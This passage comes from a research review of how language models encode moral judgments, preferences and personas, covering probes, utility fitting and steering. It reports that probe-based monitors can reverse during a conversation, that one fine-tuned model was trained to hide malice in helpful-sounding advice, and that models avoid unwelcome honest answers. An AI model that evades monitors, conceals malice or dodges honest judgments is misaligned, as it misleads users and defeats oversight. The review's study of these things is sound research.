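Freire and colleagues' 73.9% accuracy with one component was the best result across fourteen models, five prompts and two ways of combining the scenarios in a pair. The average was only about 53% to 63%, depending on the model family and the way of pairing. With 300 components, the averages were 73% to 80% and the best result was 81.84%. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), an earlier account of the work, reported 73.7% when PCA ran on differences between scenarios and at most 68.4% when it ran on single scenarios.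 In the later paper, the 73.9% came from single scenarios, so the one-component result seems sensitive to the set-up.

With 300 components, accuracy never fell as models within a family got larger, but with only one, some larger DeBERTa models did worse than smaller ones. The linear identifiability theorem allows this difference, because an invertible linear map can stretch a minor direction until it becomes the leading one.

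However, ada-002 is an embedding model rather than a plain next-token predictor. Freire and colleagues cite contrastive pre-training, which gives related texts similar vectors, as the method behind OpenAI's embeddings. The result shows that an embedding model can represent pleasantness without training on ETHICS, but it is only indirect evidence about base models.

The study also has no control for sentiment. A probe that only detected cheerful and gloomy words would get many pairs right, though it would probably get the apple and detergent pod pair wrong. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of data also makes the result more likely. A leading direction related to pleasantness is less surprising in a dataset built around pleasantness than in ordinary text.

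### Labels that a base model finds consistent

Another approach is to get the judgments from the model's answers. Base models answer moral questions badly when simply asked, so Alizadeh and colleagues used internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a method that Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model, without any human labels. For the dog story, the prompt gives the sentence, adds the claim "What I did was clearly wrong," and asks whether the claim is true or false. The search then runs as follows:

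1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Choose another example, or return to one that already has a label. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt, and take the label that the model makes most probable.
3. Repair any contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both having the label "true".
4. Keep the new label if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, keep the label with probability exp(Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
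5. Repeat from step 2.

The score of a set of labels is

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label and α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares it to pseudo-likelihood, a cheap statistical substitute for the joint probability of all the labels. Roughly, then, ICM looks for the labels that the model finds most probable together.

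Many labellings can be consistent in this sense. The labels are predictable if every condemned act is marked "true", but also if every story that mentions an animal is. The wording of the claim favours the first pattern, provided that the model already connects "wrong" with the acts that people condemn. Wen and colleagues tested a case without such a connection, using a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

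Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance when asked directly. They also tested 1,024 items from each of four parts of ETHICS. Some of the results follow.

| Items | Model | Asked directly | With ICM |
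|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |

These models can use what they encode about moral judgments to label new cases. That meets the grade of use for this one task, but it doesn't show that the judgments are encoded linearly. ICM uses the probabilities that the model assigns to "True" and "False" after a long prompt containing the story, the claim and many labelled examples. A model can answer such a prompt correctly even if no linear probe on the story alone could recover the judgment.

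A low score also doesn't show that the information is missing. On utilitarian items, Freire and colleagues' linear classifiers often scored much higher than the 60% that ICM reached with the two small models. The classifiers were trained on labels and used different models, so the comparison is loose, but the small models may well encode more about pleasantness than ICM brought out.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested statements about the rights of 213 groups of people. The base models made errors on 12% of them when asked directly and about 4% with ICM. Some of these errors may not be mistakes, because half the statements are worded as claims about how the world is. A model that denies that homeless people are equal before the law may be describing how they fare rather than what they deserve. Rewording the statements to say what people *should* have lowered the error rate for every model.

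### Were the answers in the training text?

ETHICS has been public since 2020, so the models may have trained on some of its items and labels. The longer commonsense items come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. Training data from Reddit could include the same stories along with their verdicts. Norm Bank isn't an independent check, because it includes the commonsense part of ETHICS.

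Alizadeh and colleagues describe no test for such overlap in their main text. Removing exact copies might not be enough. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes evidence that models also memorize text by combining passages that only partly match. Another reason for suspicion is that Mistral's 96% on commonsense items exceeds the 93.9% agreement between the test labels and the annotators in India, so this small base model may have memorized some answers.

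If a model learns to judge the dog story by training on forum verdicts about a thousand other pets, that is how pretraining should produce a moral concept. But the test is misleading if the model recalls the verdict on the test item itself. Researchers can separate the two cases by using items written after the model's training ended.

### Moral themes and moral verdicts

Probes test for linear access more directly, but many detect what a text is about rather than what people would conclude from it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers seven base models and five themes from moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each theme, the researchers averaged a model's activations on about 200 scenarios and subtracted the average for breaches of ordinary social norms. They then tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people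 had labelled by theme.

All 35 combinations of model and theme showed some separation between posts with the theme and posts without it, measured at the layer where separation was greatest. In the weakest combinations, a post with the theme outscored a post without it only slightly more than 55% of the time, which is close to chance. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, posts without the theme tended to score higher at about a third of the layers, and post-training reduced this share to 4%. Post-training also strengthened the care direction in that model but weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B.

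The comparison with social norms makes it unlikely that the directions only detect rule-breaking. But a post that praises loyalty and one that condemns a betrayal have the same theme, so separating themes isn't the same as judging acts.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, to distinguish morally loaded sentences from matched neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". All six reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, but each test set had only about 16 sentences, so the true accuracy could be as low as 79%.

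The angles between the probes' directions are more informative. The moral probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, while those of six non-moral probes, for properties such as tense, topic and sentiment, averaged 0.013. The moral directions therefore have something in common, though Reblitz-Richardson points out that it might be emotional charge rather than morality. The comparison is also uneven, because betrayal, cheating and cruelty are all bad things that people do, while there is no reason to expect tense and topic to share a direction. Probes for six kinds of non-moral badness would be a fairer control.

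### Wrong, or just bad?

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses controls of this kind to test 14 models, half of them base models. The tests use new pairs of phrases that differ by a few words. Moral pairs contrast acts such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Other pairs differ in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a further group contrasts better and worse situations in which nobody's conduct is at issue. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, rated how moral the difference in each pair was on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

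Liga and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that affect the verdict. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For each model, they picked ten heads that strongly affected whether the model continued a phrase ending in "is morally" with approval or condemnation. They chose these heads using pairs that weren't in the test, so the test wasn't biased towards success.

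The same heads were just as important for other norms as for moral ones. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt included "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Without that word, their share was also the same for phrases in which something good or bad happened to a person. Removing the heads' output reduced the models' preference for the better version of a pair by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 ETHICS scenarios, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing the output of ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

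This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy, because it shows that the models use these heads when they evaluate an act. But the heads seem to carry a general evaluation of good and bad. The models also contain specifically moral information. After five examples, they could name the standard at stake, such as morality or etiquette, for 81% to 92% of prompts. Removing the direction that carries this information changed the moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

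A probe for "wrong" may therefore be measuring something closer to "bad for somebody". The expired meat example fits both descriptions, but a vet's injection hurts the dog without being wrong, and padding a timesheet is wrong but pleasant for the person who does it. Testing a probe on cases like these would show which concept it has found.

A single word in a prompt can also mislead researchers. Liga and colleagues examined sparse autoencoder features that seemed to distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones, and found that most of them responded mainly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt.

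### When moral concepts become separable

OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can track how a model's representation of a concept changes during pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 early versions of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 training steps.

| What the probe distinguishes | Step at which it becomes separable |
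|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral words | 1,000 |
| Positive and negative descriptions | 2,000 |
| Better and worse versions of the same act | about 5,000 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 6,000 |

The third row is the closest to a moral judgment. Its sentences share a main verb and differ in a milder word, as when someone lies to protect a brother or lies to humiliate him. By step 5,000, the model had trained on about 10 billion tokens, roughly half a percent of the 2.2 trillion used to train the finished version.

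Even these sentences contain clues in single words, and a classifier that only counted words was right 63% of the time. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained the probe on three kinds of contrast, such as motive and consequence, and tested it on a fourth that shared almost no key words with them. The probe was right 84.8% of the time and the word-counting classifier 59.8%. This is good evidence that a linear probe can detect something beyond vocabulary. It may not rule out sentiment, since "humiliate" is an unpleasant word as well as a sign of a bad act. But some pairs are evidence against that explanation. For example, giving bread to a hungry stranger is kinder than giving it to a wealthy one, although "hungry" is the less pleasant word.

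The average cosine similarity between the six moral directions rose from 0.06 at the start of training to 0.34 by step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. This resembles the rise and fall that Yang and colleagues predicted for a concept's directions in different contexts. Their prediction came from a very simple network and seems to hold in a real one, but one run of one model can't confirm their theory.

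When Reblitz-Richardson measured the directions for different kinds of wrong as differences between averages, as Yang and colleagues define them, their cosine similarity was 0.41. At that similarity, if the groups of sentences were four standard deviations apart, Yang and colleagues' formula would give a probe trained on one kind of wrong an error rate of about 21% on another.

### Which answer people prefer

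Moral judgment is only part of what people value, and developers more often need to know which of two answers a person prefers. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. They compared pretrained models with their preference-trained versions on three standard datasets. Each cell in the table gives the probes' accuracy before and after post-training.

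| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58.2%, 57.7% | 61.5%, 61.0% | 57.7%, 59.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.6%, 62.8% | 60.2%, 62.3% | 62.1%, 60.0% |
| Nectar | 77.7%, 79.4% | 79.0%, 80.4% | 75.3%, 76.3% |

The two versions differ by at most 2.1 points, which is within the margin of error. Whatever these probes detect was already linearly accessible after pretraining.

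Of the three datasets, only HH-RLHF records choices made by people. GPT-4 supplied the rankings for the other two. Galatolo and Beloucif argue that the probes are close to the highest possible accuracy on HH-RLHF, since two annotators agree only about 63% of the time. But the best possible predictor could do better than 63%. If annotators disagree equally often on every pair, a predictor that always chose the majority answer would match a single annotator about 76% of the time. The limit is 63% only if the annotators are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on all the rest.

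Galatolo and Beloucif also report very large effect sizes, with Cohen's d between 2.63 and 3.75 across all dimensions. Effect sizes that large would let a classifier separate two normal distributions along one direction with more than 90% accuracy. The probes' accuracy was only modest, and it is a better guide than the effect sizes to how separable the responses are.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the prompt's topic, but it could succeed by detecting style or length. On Nectar, the dataset with the highest accuracy, the probe's errors tended to occur where the two responses differed in length, which suggests that length was one of its cues. Memorised labels are a less likely explanation for the accuracy, because a probe on Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, still reached 78.3%.

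The smallest model, the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B, contained information that probes could access but that it did not use in its answers. When asked which response was better, it was right only about half the time on all three datasets, although probes on the same model did better than chance.

Galatolo and Beloucif took conversations from PRISM, a dataset collected from people in many countries, and grouped them by the annotators' age and location. The preferred and rejected responses had distinct average representations in the pretrained model, but the difference was much smaller or absent after standard post-training. Preference training may therefore hide distinctions that matter to people outside the groups whose choices developers used. The evidence for this is mainly visual, so a comparison of probe accuracy is still needed.

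Preference-training methods also differ in how they affect a model's representation of preferences. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods to three instruction-tuned models. Two methods made preferences easier for a linear probe to detect, two made little difference, and two made them harder to detect in Llama and Qwen. Training a model to satisfy preferences therefore needn't make those preferences easier for a linear probe to detect. Because the models had already been instruction-tuned, the results don't show what pretraining contributed.

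All these probes predict what raters prefer. Probes for a model's own choices need a different kind of evidence.

### What characters believe and intend

To distinguish a careless narrator from a cruel one, a model has to represent what the narrator believed about the meat. Psychologists study this ability with false-belief stories, in which the reader knows something that a character doesn't. For example, the reader might learn that the narrator's roommate swapped the fresh meat for expired meat while the narrator was out.

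*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes on the attention heads of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Some probes predicted what a character believed, and others what an all-knowing reader would believe. Both worked, but the models' linear representations favoured the reader's view. A small neural network did better than the linear probes, so some of the belief information is probably nonlinear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that adding the probes' directions to the activations changed the models' answers to questions about beliefs, so there is also some causal evidence.

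The stories provide a control, because a probe that only detected the facts would get the character's false beliefs wrong. Wording is a bigger problem, because Bortoletto and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, found that representations of a character's beliefs changed with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter, while those of the reader's view were fairly stable. Larger models and instruction-tuned models represented beliefs better and more reliably. A base model may therefore represent characters less well than these results suggest.

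There is less evidence about goals and intentions. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports linearly separable representations of a protagonist's beliefs in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that also takes video as input. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) extends probing to characters' goals in models of this type, and finds that the activations for some wrong descriptions of a goal overlap with those for right ones. Neither study isolates what a model learns by predicting text. For networks trained only on text, the clearest results are still Andreas's classifier for types of author and the single neuron that tracked a reviewer's opinion. A probe for whether the narrator meant to harm the dog would need stories that describe the same act and outcome but differ in motive, with the motive expressed in many ways.

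### Is common knowledge the easiest to read?

The guarantee for natural tasks is strongest when people often state the verdict in plain words. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. Loaded words become separable before judgments that depend on context, and ICM does best on commonsense morality, which has forums devoted to it. The reader's view of a story, which the text usually states, is easier to detect than a character's mistaken belief, which readers often have to infer.

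Other results fit the prediction less well. People often write about what is pleasant and unpleasant, yet ICM did worst on the utilitarian items. This could be because the items require comparing two unrelated experiences, which people rarely do. But that explanation depends on what counts as an expression of the judgment, and with a flexible enough definition the prediction could fit any result. Nearly every sentence in the corpus is also an example of grammar, yet grammar became separable later than moral vocabulary. The results may depend more on how clearly a single word signals the answer than on how common the subject is.

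The differences between tasks also have simpler explanations. The commonsense items are the most likely to have appeared in the training text, while the utilitarian items require a comparison instead of a single verdict. None of these studies counted how often the relevant judgments appear in a model's training data. OLMo's developers release both that data and the intermediate models. Researchers could use them to test whether moral concepts that people state often become separable earlier in training than those people state rarely, with test items matched for length, format and sentiment.

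## The preferences a model acts on and the persona it adopts

A model can predict which acts people condemn without avoiding those acts itself. Researchers study a model's own preferences by offering it choices and looking for a pattern in what it picks.

### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders to estimate how often a model picks one over the other.

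They then fitted a model of choice from psychology, named after Louis Thurstone. Each outcome o has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that helping the narrator write an apology has a mean utility of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and that helping to hide expired meat in the dog's dinner has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then 1, and the model picks the apology with probability Φ(1.5), or about 93%. Adding the same number to every mean changes nothing, so a utility has meaning only in comparison with others.

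No set of utilities fits a model's choices well if they form cycles, such as preferring the apology to a poem, the poem to a recipe, and the recipe to the apology. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices on new pairs more accurately.

Some models kept answering "A" to a pair of options regardless of their order. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 choice, which is interpreted as indifference when the utilities are fitted. Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging by showing that it made the utilities much better at predicting other choices.

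They also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes' utilities predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted ones. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this, because each probe's input came from only one option. The result is closer to relational linearity, with the choice playing the role of the question.

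However, low circularity shows only that a model's answers follow a single scale, which might be its estimate of what most people would prefer. A model asked which of two animals is heavier would also give few circular answers, and a probe could probably decode the animals' weight. One network can also produce several scales. When Llama 3.3 70B answered as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13.

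### Choices with consequences

A model that chooses between imaginary outcomes doesn't have to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgment, and questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. They would presumably avoid "Was I wrong to feed my neighbor's dog expired meat?" for both reasons. An unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would pick an otherwise identical alternative about 86% of the time.

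A preference that governs behaviour should affect more than the choices used to measure it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each entry was written for preferred the work for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

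The models had room to improve, since urging them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse than promising nothing. A model may not treat a sponsor's promise in a prompt as real, but the result still makes it hard to describe the fitted utilities as goals that the model pursues whenever it can, rather than as a description of how it answers when offered a choice.

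### Finding the preference in the activations

Gilg and colleagues searched for something inside the model that corresponds to such choices. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and had each model choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict that utility from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task. They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

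On the test tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the probe was tested on a topic left out of its training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

Some of this accuracy could come from each task's topic. The baseline probe on a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, did worse than the probes on the language models, and the gap widened on unfamiliar topics. Still, a better description of the task might produce the same advantage.

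Changing what the model prefers while keeping the task fixed is more informative. In one test, Gilg and colleagues gave the model a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated by talks on AI or bored by them. When they compared the two versions on the same tasks, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

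### When the persona turns evil

One of their tests used a persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering. They paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics, followed each request with a compliant response presented as the model's own, and recorded the probe's score at the end of that response. The table gives the average score for harmful responses minus the average for benign ones.

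| | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The change of sign implies that the network combines information about the response with information about the persona. Suppose the activations held only two separate facts: h, which is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a benign one, and e, which is 1 under the evil persona and 0 otherwise. A linear probe would compute uh + ve + b, so the difference between harmful and benign would be u under either persona. For the difference to change, the activations must contain something that depends on h and e together, such as their product. As with the household's rule about meat, whether a task suits the speaker depends on the combination of task and speaker, and a linear probe can track it only if the network has already combined them.

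The encoder's difference changed too, so its vectors must also combine the two to some extent. In a similar test with true and false statements, a prompt telling the model to lie reversed the encoder's scores as well. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder isn't a purely descriptive baseline. The reversal for harm occurred only on Gemma at the end of the response. At the end of the request, and on Qwen at either point, the evil persona only shrank the difference.

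In a separate experiment, Gilg and colleagues measured whole sets of preferences by fitting utilities for six personas besides the Assistant, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should predict the evil persona's choices slightly worse than chance. The Assistant's probe instead predicted those choices with a correlation of +0.24 when applied to Gemma's activations under the evil persona.

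That rules out the simplest explanation, but a correlation of 0.24 is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variance. Across pairs of personas other than the Assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.43 with the utilities of the active persona and at 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. So the predictions change with the active persona but still follow the training persona's preferences more closely. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation for a persona left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71. Some of what a probe learns from a single persona is evidently specific to that persona, and training on several helps to remove it.

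### Steering, and where the results break down

To test whether the probe's direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other, using at most 6% of the activations' average size. At the largest amount, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time, and reversing the signs lowered that task's share to about 1%. A random direction had no effect. The same vector worked under the other six personas, moving the share from about 5% to 95% on average, so it could make the evil persona pick a kind task over a cruel one. They chose the 6% limit after looking at the results, so the near-perfect rates are less impressive than they appear.

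Steering changed Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, against 94 for Gemma, even though Qwen's probe was slightly more accurate at the layers compared. Much stronger steering didn't help. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen's architecture, which sends each word through only some of its components, may be harder to steer. Still, the result shows that a probe can be accurate without giving control over a model's choices.

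Even on Gemma, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same when Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from the activations. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process. Each new probe was at right angles to the earlier ones and predicted utilities almost as well on the same mix of tasks. Only the original generalised to unfamiliar topics, although the second followed the personas' preferences nearly as well, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. A steering effect doesn't show that a preference is represented by a single direction, and Gilg and colleagues claim only that there is at least one direction that represents it.

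The most awkward result came from fine-tuning Qwen into a sadist. Probes trained on the sadist and on the original Assistant failed almost completely to predict each other's utilities, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the Assistant's probe predicted the choices of eleven fine-tuned characters better than the similarity between their utilities and the Assistant's would suggest. One of these characters was trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice. The two experiments differ in model, character and fine-tuning method, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

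### A direction that reverses during a conversation

A persona can also change without any explicit instruction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked linear directions in Gemma 3 27B during a conversation. They appended a yes-or-no question, answered it with either "yes" or "no", and trained a classifier on the activations to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. They built a similar classifier for ethics.

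Both classifiers worked on isolated questions. But after the user announced that it was opposite day and a few examples of reversed answers followed, both classifiers' scores reversed, so unethical answers scored as ethical. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the classifiers had learned which answer the model ought to give, which is normally the true or ethical one. They therefore retrained the factuality classifier with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to identify true answers even when the model was supposed to give false ones.

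The more robust direction still reversed in other conversations. The researchers replayed one conversation as if Gemma had written it, in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. By the end, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones, while answers to general science questions kept roughly their original scores. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

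Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even when they contained equally strange claims. Writing about a poisoner may therefore leave a model's moral directions mostly intact, whereas speaking as the poisoner might reverse them. This is an extrapolation, because the conversations were about factual claims, and Lampinen and colleagues tested ethics only with opposite day. The changes were barely visible in the 4B model, larger in the 12B model and largest in the 27B model.

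This is a problem for anyone who monitors a model with a probe. A classifier for "wrong" that performs perfectly on single sentences could give inverted scores an hour into a conversation, and its accuracy on the original test would not predict the failure. Steering can fail in the same way. A vector that normally pushed Gemma towards "yes" pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation, though its effect was unchanged after a conversation about consciousness.

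### One axis for good and true

The reversals make more sense if such directions track what the speaker would endorse. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found such a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by asking the model to support or oppose statements about contested issues and taking the leading principal component of its activations. At layer 28, this direction explained 26.3% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's verdict.

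The same direction separated positive words from negative ones, and true claims about alphabetical order from false ones. Its scores correlated at 0.96 with those of a direction fitted to the words, and at 0.995 with those of a direction fitted to the alphabet claims. Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis, because it covers both what is good and what is true.

The 0.995 correlation is less remarkable than it looks. If true claims score near +1 and false claims near −1 on two directions, with independent scatter of about 0.07, the scores will correlate at 0.995 even if the directions share nothing else. The steering results are better evidence. Pushing along the axis changed how the model classified the mood of news headlines. It also changed the model's choice between "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". The model's arguments changed too. It defended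 the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by reasoning that "i" comes before "h".

Similar axes appeared in all eight instruction-tuned models that Lu and colleagues tested. In the smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones, which suggests that it represents what whoever is speaking agrees with, rather than what is true. Results from Gilg and colleagues' preference probe are consistent with this. They trained the probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. The probe may be detecting a general readiness to go along with something, which would include wanting to do a task.

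### The speaker as a hidden cause

Andreas's picture of language models as models of writers offers an explanation. If the speaker's character is a hidden cause of the text, a good predictor has to estimate it from the context x and weigh the possible choices accordingly:

P(choice | x) = Σ_k P(speaker k | x) P(choice | speaker k, x).

Suppose a helpful speaker would choose the apology over the poisoned dinner 95% of the time, and a cruel one 10% of the time. With no persona prompt, the model gives the helpful speaker a probability of 0.99 and so chooses the apology 94% of the time. The Damien Kross prompt raises the probability of the cruel speaker to 0.95, so the model chooses the apology only 14% of the time, and the log-odds of that choice fall from 2.8 to −1.8. The prompt changes the model's estimate of who is talking, but not what it has learned about dogs or about what people condemn.

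A representation of these probabilities should vary with the speaker, so under the latent-variable account we should expect preference scores to depend on the persona. A score that stayed the same for every character would have been hard to reconcile with that account. We should also expect the score to vary between turns in the argument between two copies of a model, because each new turn identifies a different speaker.

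It isn't strong confirmation, though, because there is an obvious alternative explanation. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and a model that obeys "you adore cheese" needs activations that change with the instruction, whether or not it infers anything about speakers. Gilg and colleagues argue that the model isn't merely obeying the persona prompt, because steering could make a persona choose tasks its prompt told it to despise. The replayed conversations are also hard to explain as obedience, since the chakra conversation changed the scores without telling the model to believe in chakras.

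The account also doesn't imply that different speakers should share a direction. A network could predict every character correctly with a separate mechanism for each. Using one variable for roughly how much the current speaker would like something would save capacity, and Gemma seems to partly do this. Fine-tuning should then work like a very persuasive persona prompt, changing which speaker the model expects and leaving the variable in place. The results for the Llama characters fit that prediction, but those for the Qwen sadist contradict it.

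Every persona might also be a mask over one underlying agent with its own preferences, but the probe results are evidence against that agent resembling the Assistant, at least in the features the probes detect. If it did, the probes' errors on other personas should lean towards the Assistant's preferences. After allowing for the active persona and the one used to train the probe, the predictions leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's preferences than towards the Assistant's.

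### What these experiments imply about pretraining

Gilg and colleagues, Lampinen and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues ran their main experiments on post-trained models, and Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models for most of their work. The findings therefore apply to models that have been through both pretraining and post-training. We can't tell from them whether text prediction or post-training produced the preference direction, the shared axis or the coherent utilities.

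Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest overlapping pretraining data as the cause. But developers also train these models to be similar assistants, which could have the same effect. Lu and colleagues likewise think their axis probably emerges during pretraining, and call for tests on base models.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models begin to represent the traits that make up a persona early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four traits, including evil and sycophancy, from intermediate versions of the base model OLMo-3-7B. A base model has no assistant to instruct, so they described a character called Alex who means harm and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. The first usable directions appeared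 after about 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions could still steer the finished chatbot, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those of the final base model. Humour, however, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 2 27B before and after post-training. They averaged activations over text written in the voices of up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and found that the main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two versions. The post-trained version wrote all the text, so this shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them, but not that it would portray them in the same way.

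Post-training can also strengthen mechanisms already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and reports that attention heads carrying a user's stated opinion already existed in the base model. Among the early-layer heads, the ten strongest in the chat version had an effect of 0.116 there, compared with 0.051 in the base model. A preference direction could likewise be weak in the base model and become dominant after post-training.

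None of these studies measured choices in a base model. The decisive experiment would combine Alex with the method of Gilg and colleagues. Researchers would give a series of OLMo checkpoints short scenes in which a named character must pick one of two tasks. One character would be kind, one cruel and several would have ordinary tastes, while some scenes would not describe the character. The researchers would compute each character's utilities from the probabilities of the two continuations, averaged over both task orders. They would then train a probe on the kind character's utilities and test it on the other characters' utilities, comparing the results with the baselines already in use: a text encoder, the correlation between the characters' utilities, and a network with random weights. They would also give the model the same scenes, word for word, after each stage of post-training.

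If the probe predicts the cruel character's choices in the base model better than those baselines, and its scores for harmful and benign tasks swap order, then predicting text was enough to produce a shared representation of preference that depends on the speaker. If this happens only after post-training, then post-training created that representation, or at least made it linear. The scenes without a description would test whether the base model has settled preferences of its own. If its choices there shift with the setting, so that a vets' forum and a forum for feuding neighbors give different utilities, then it has no such preferences for post-training to preserve.

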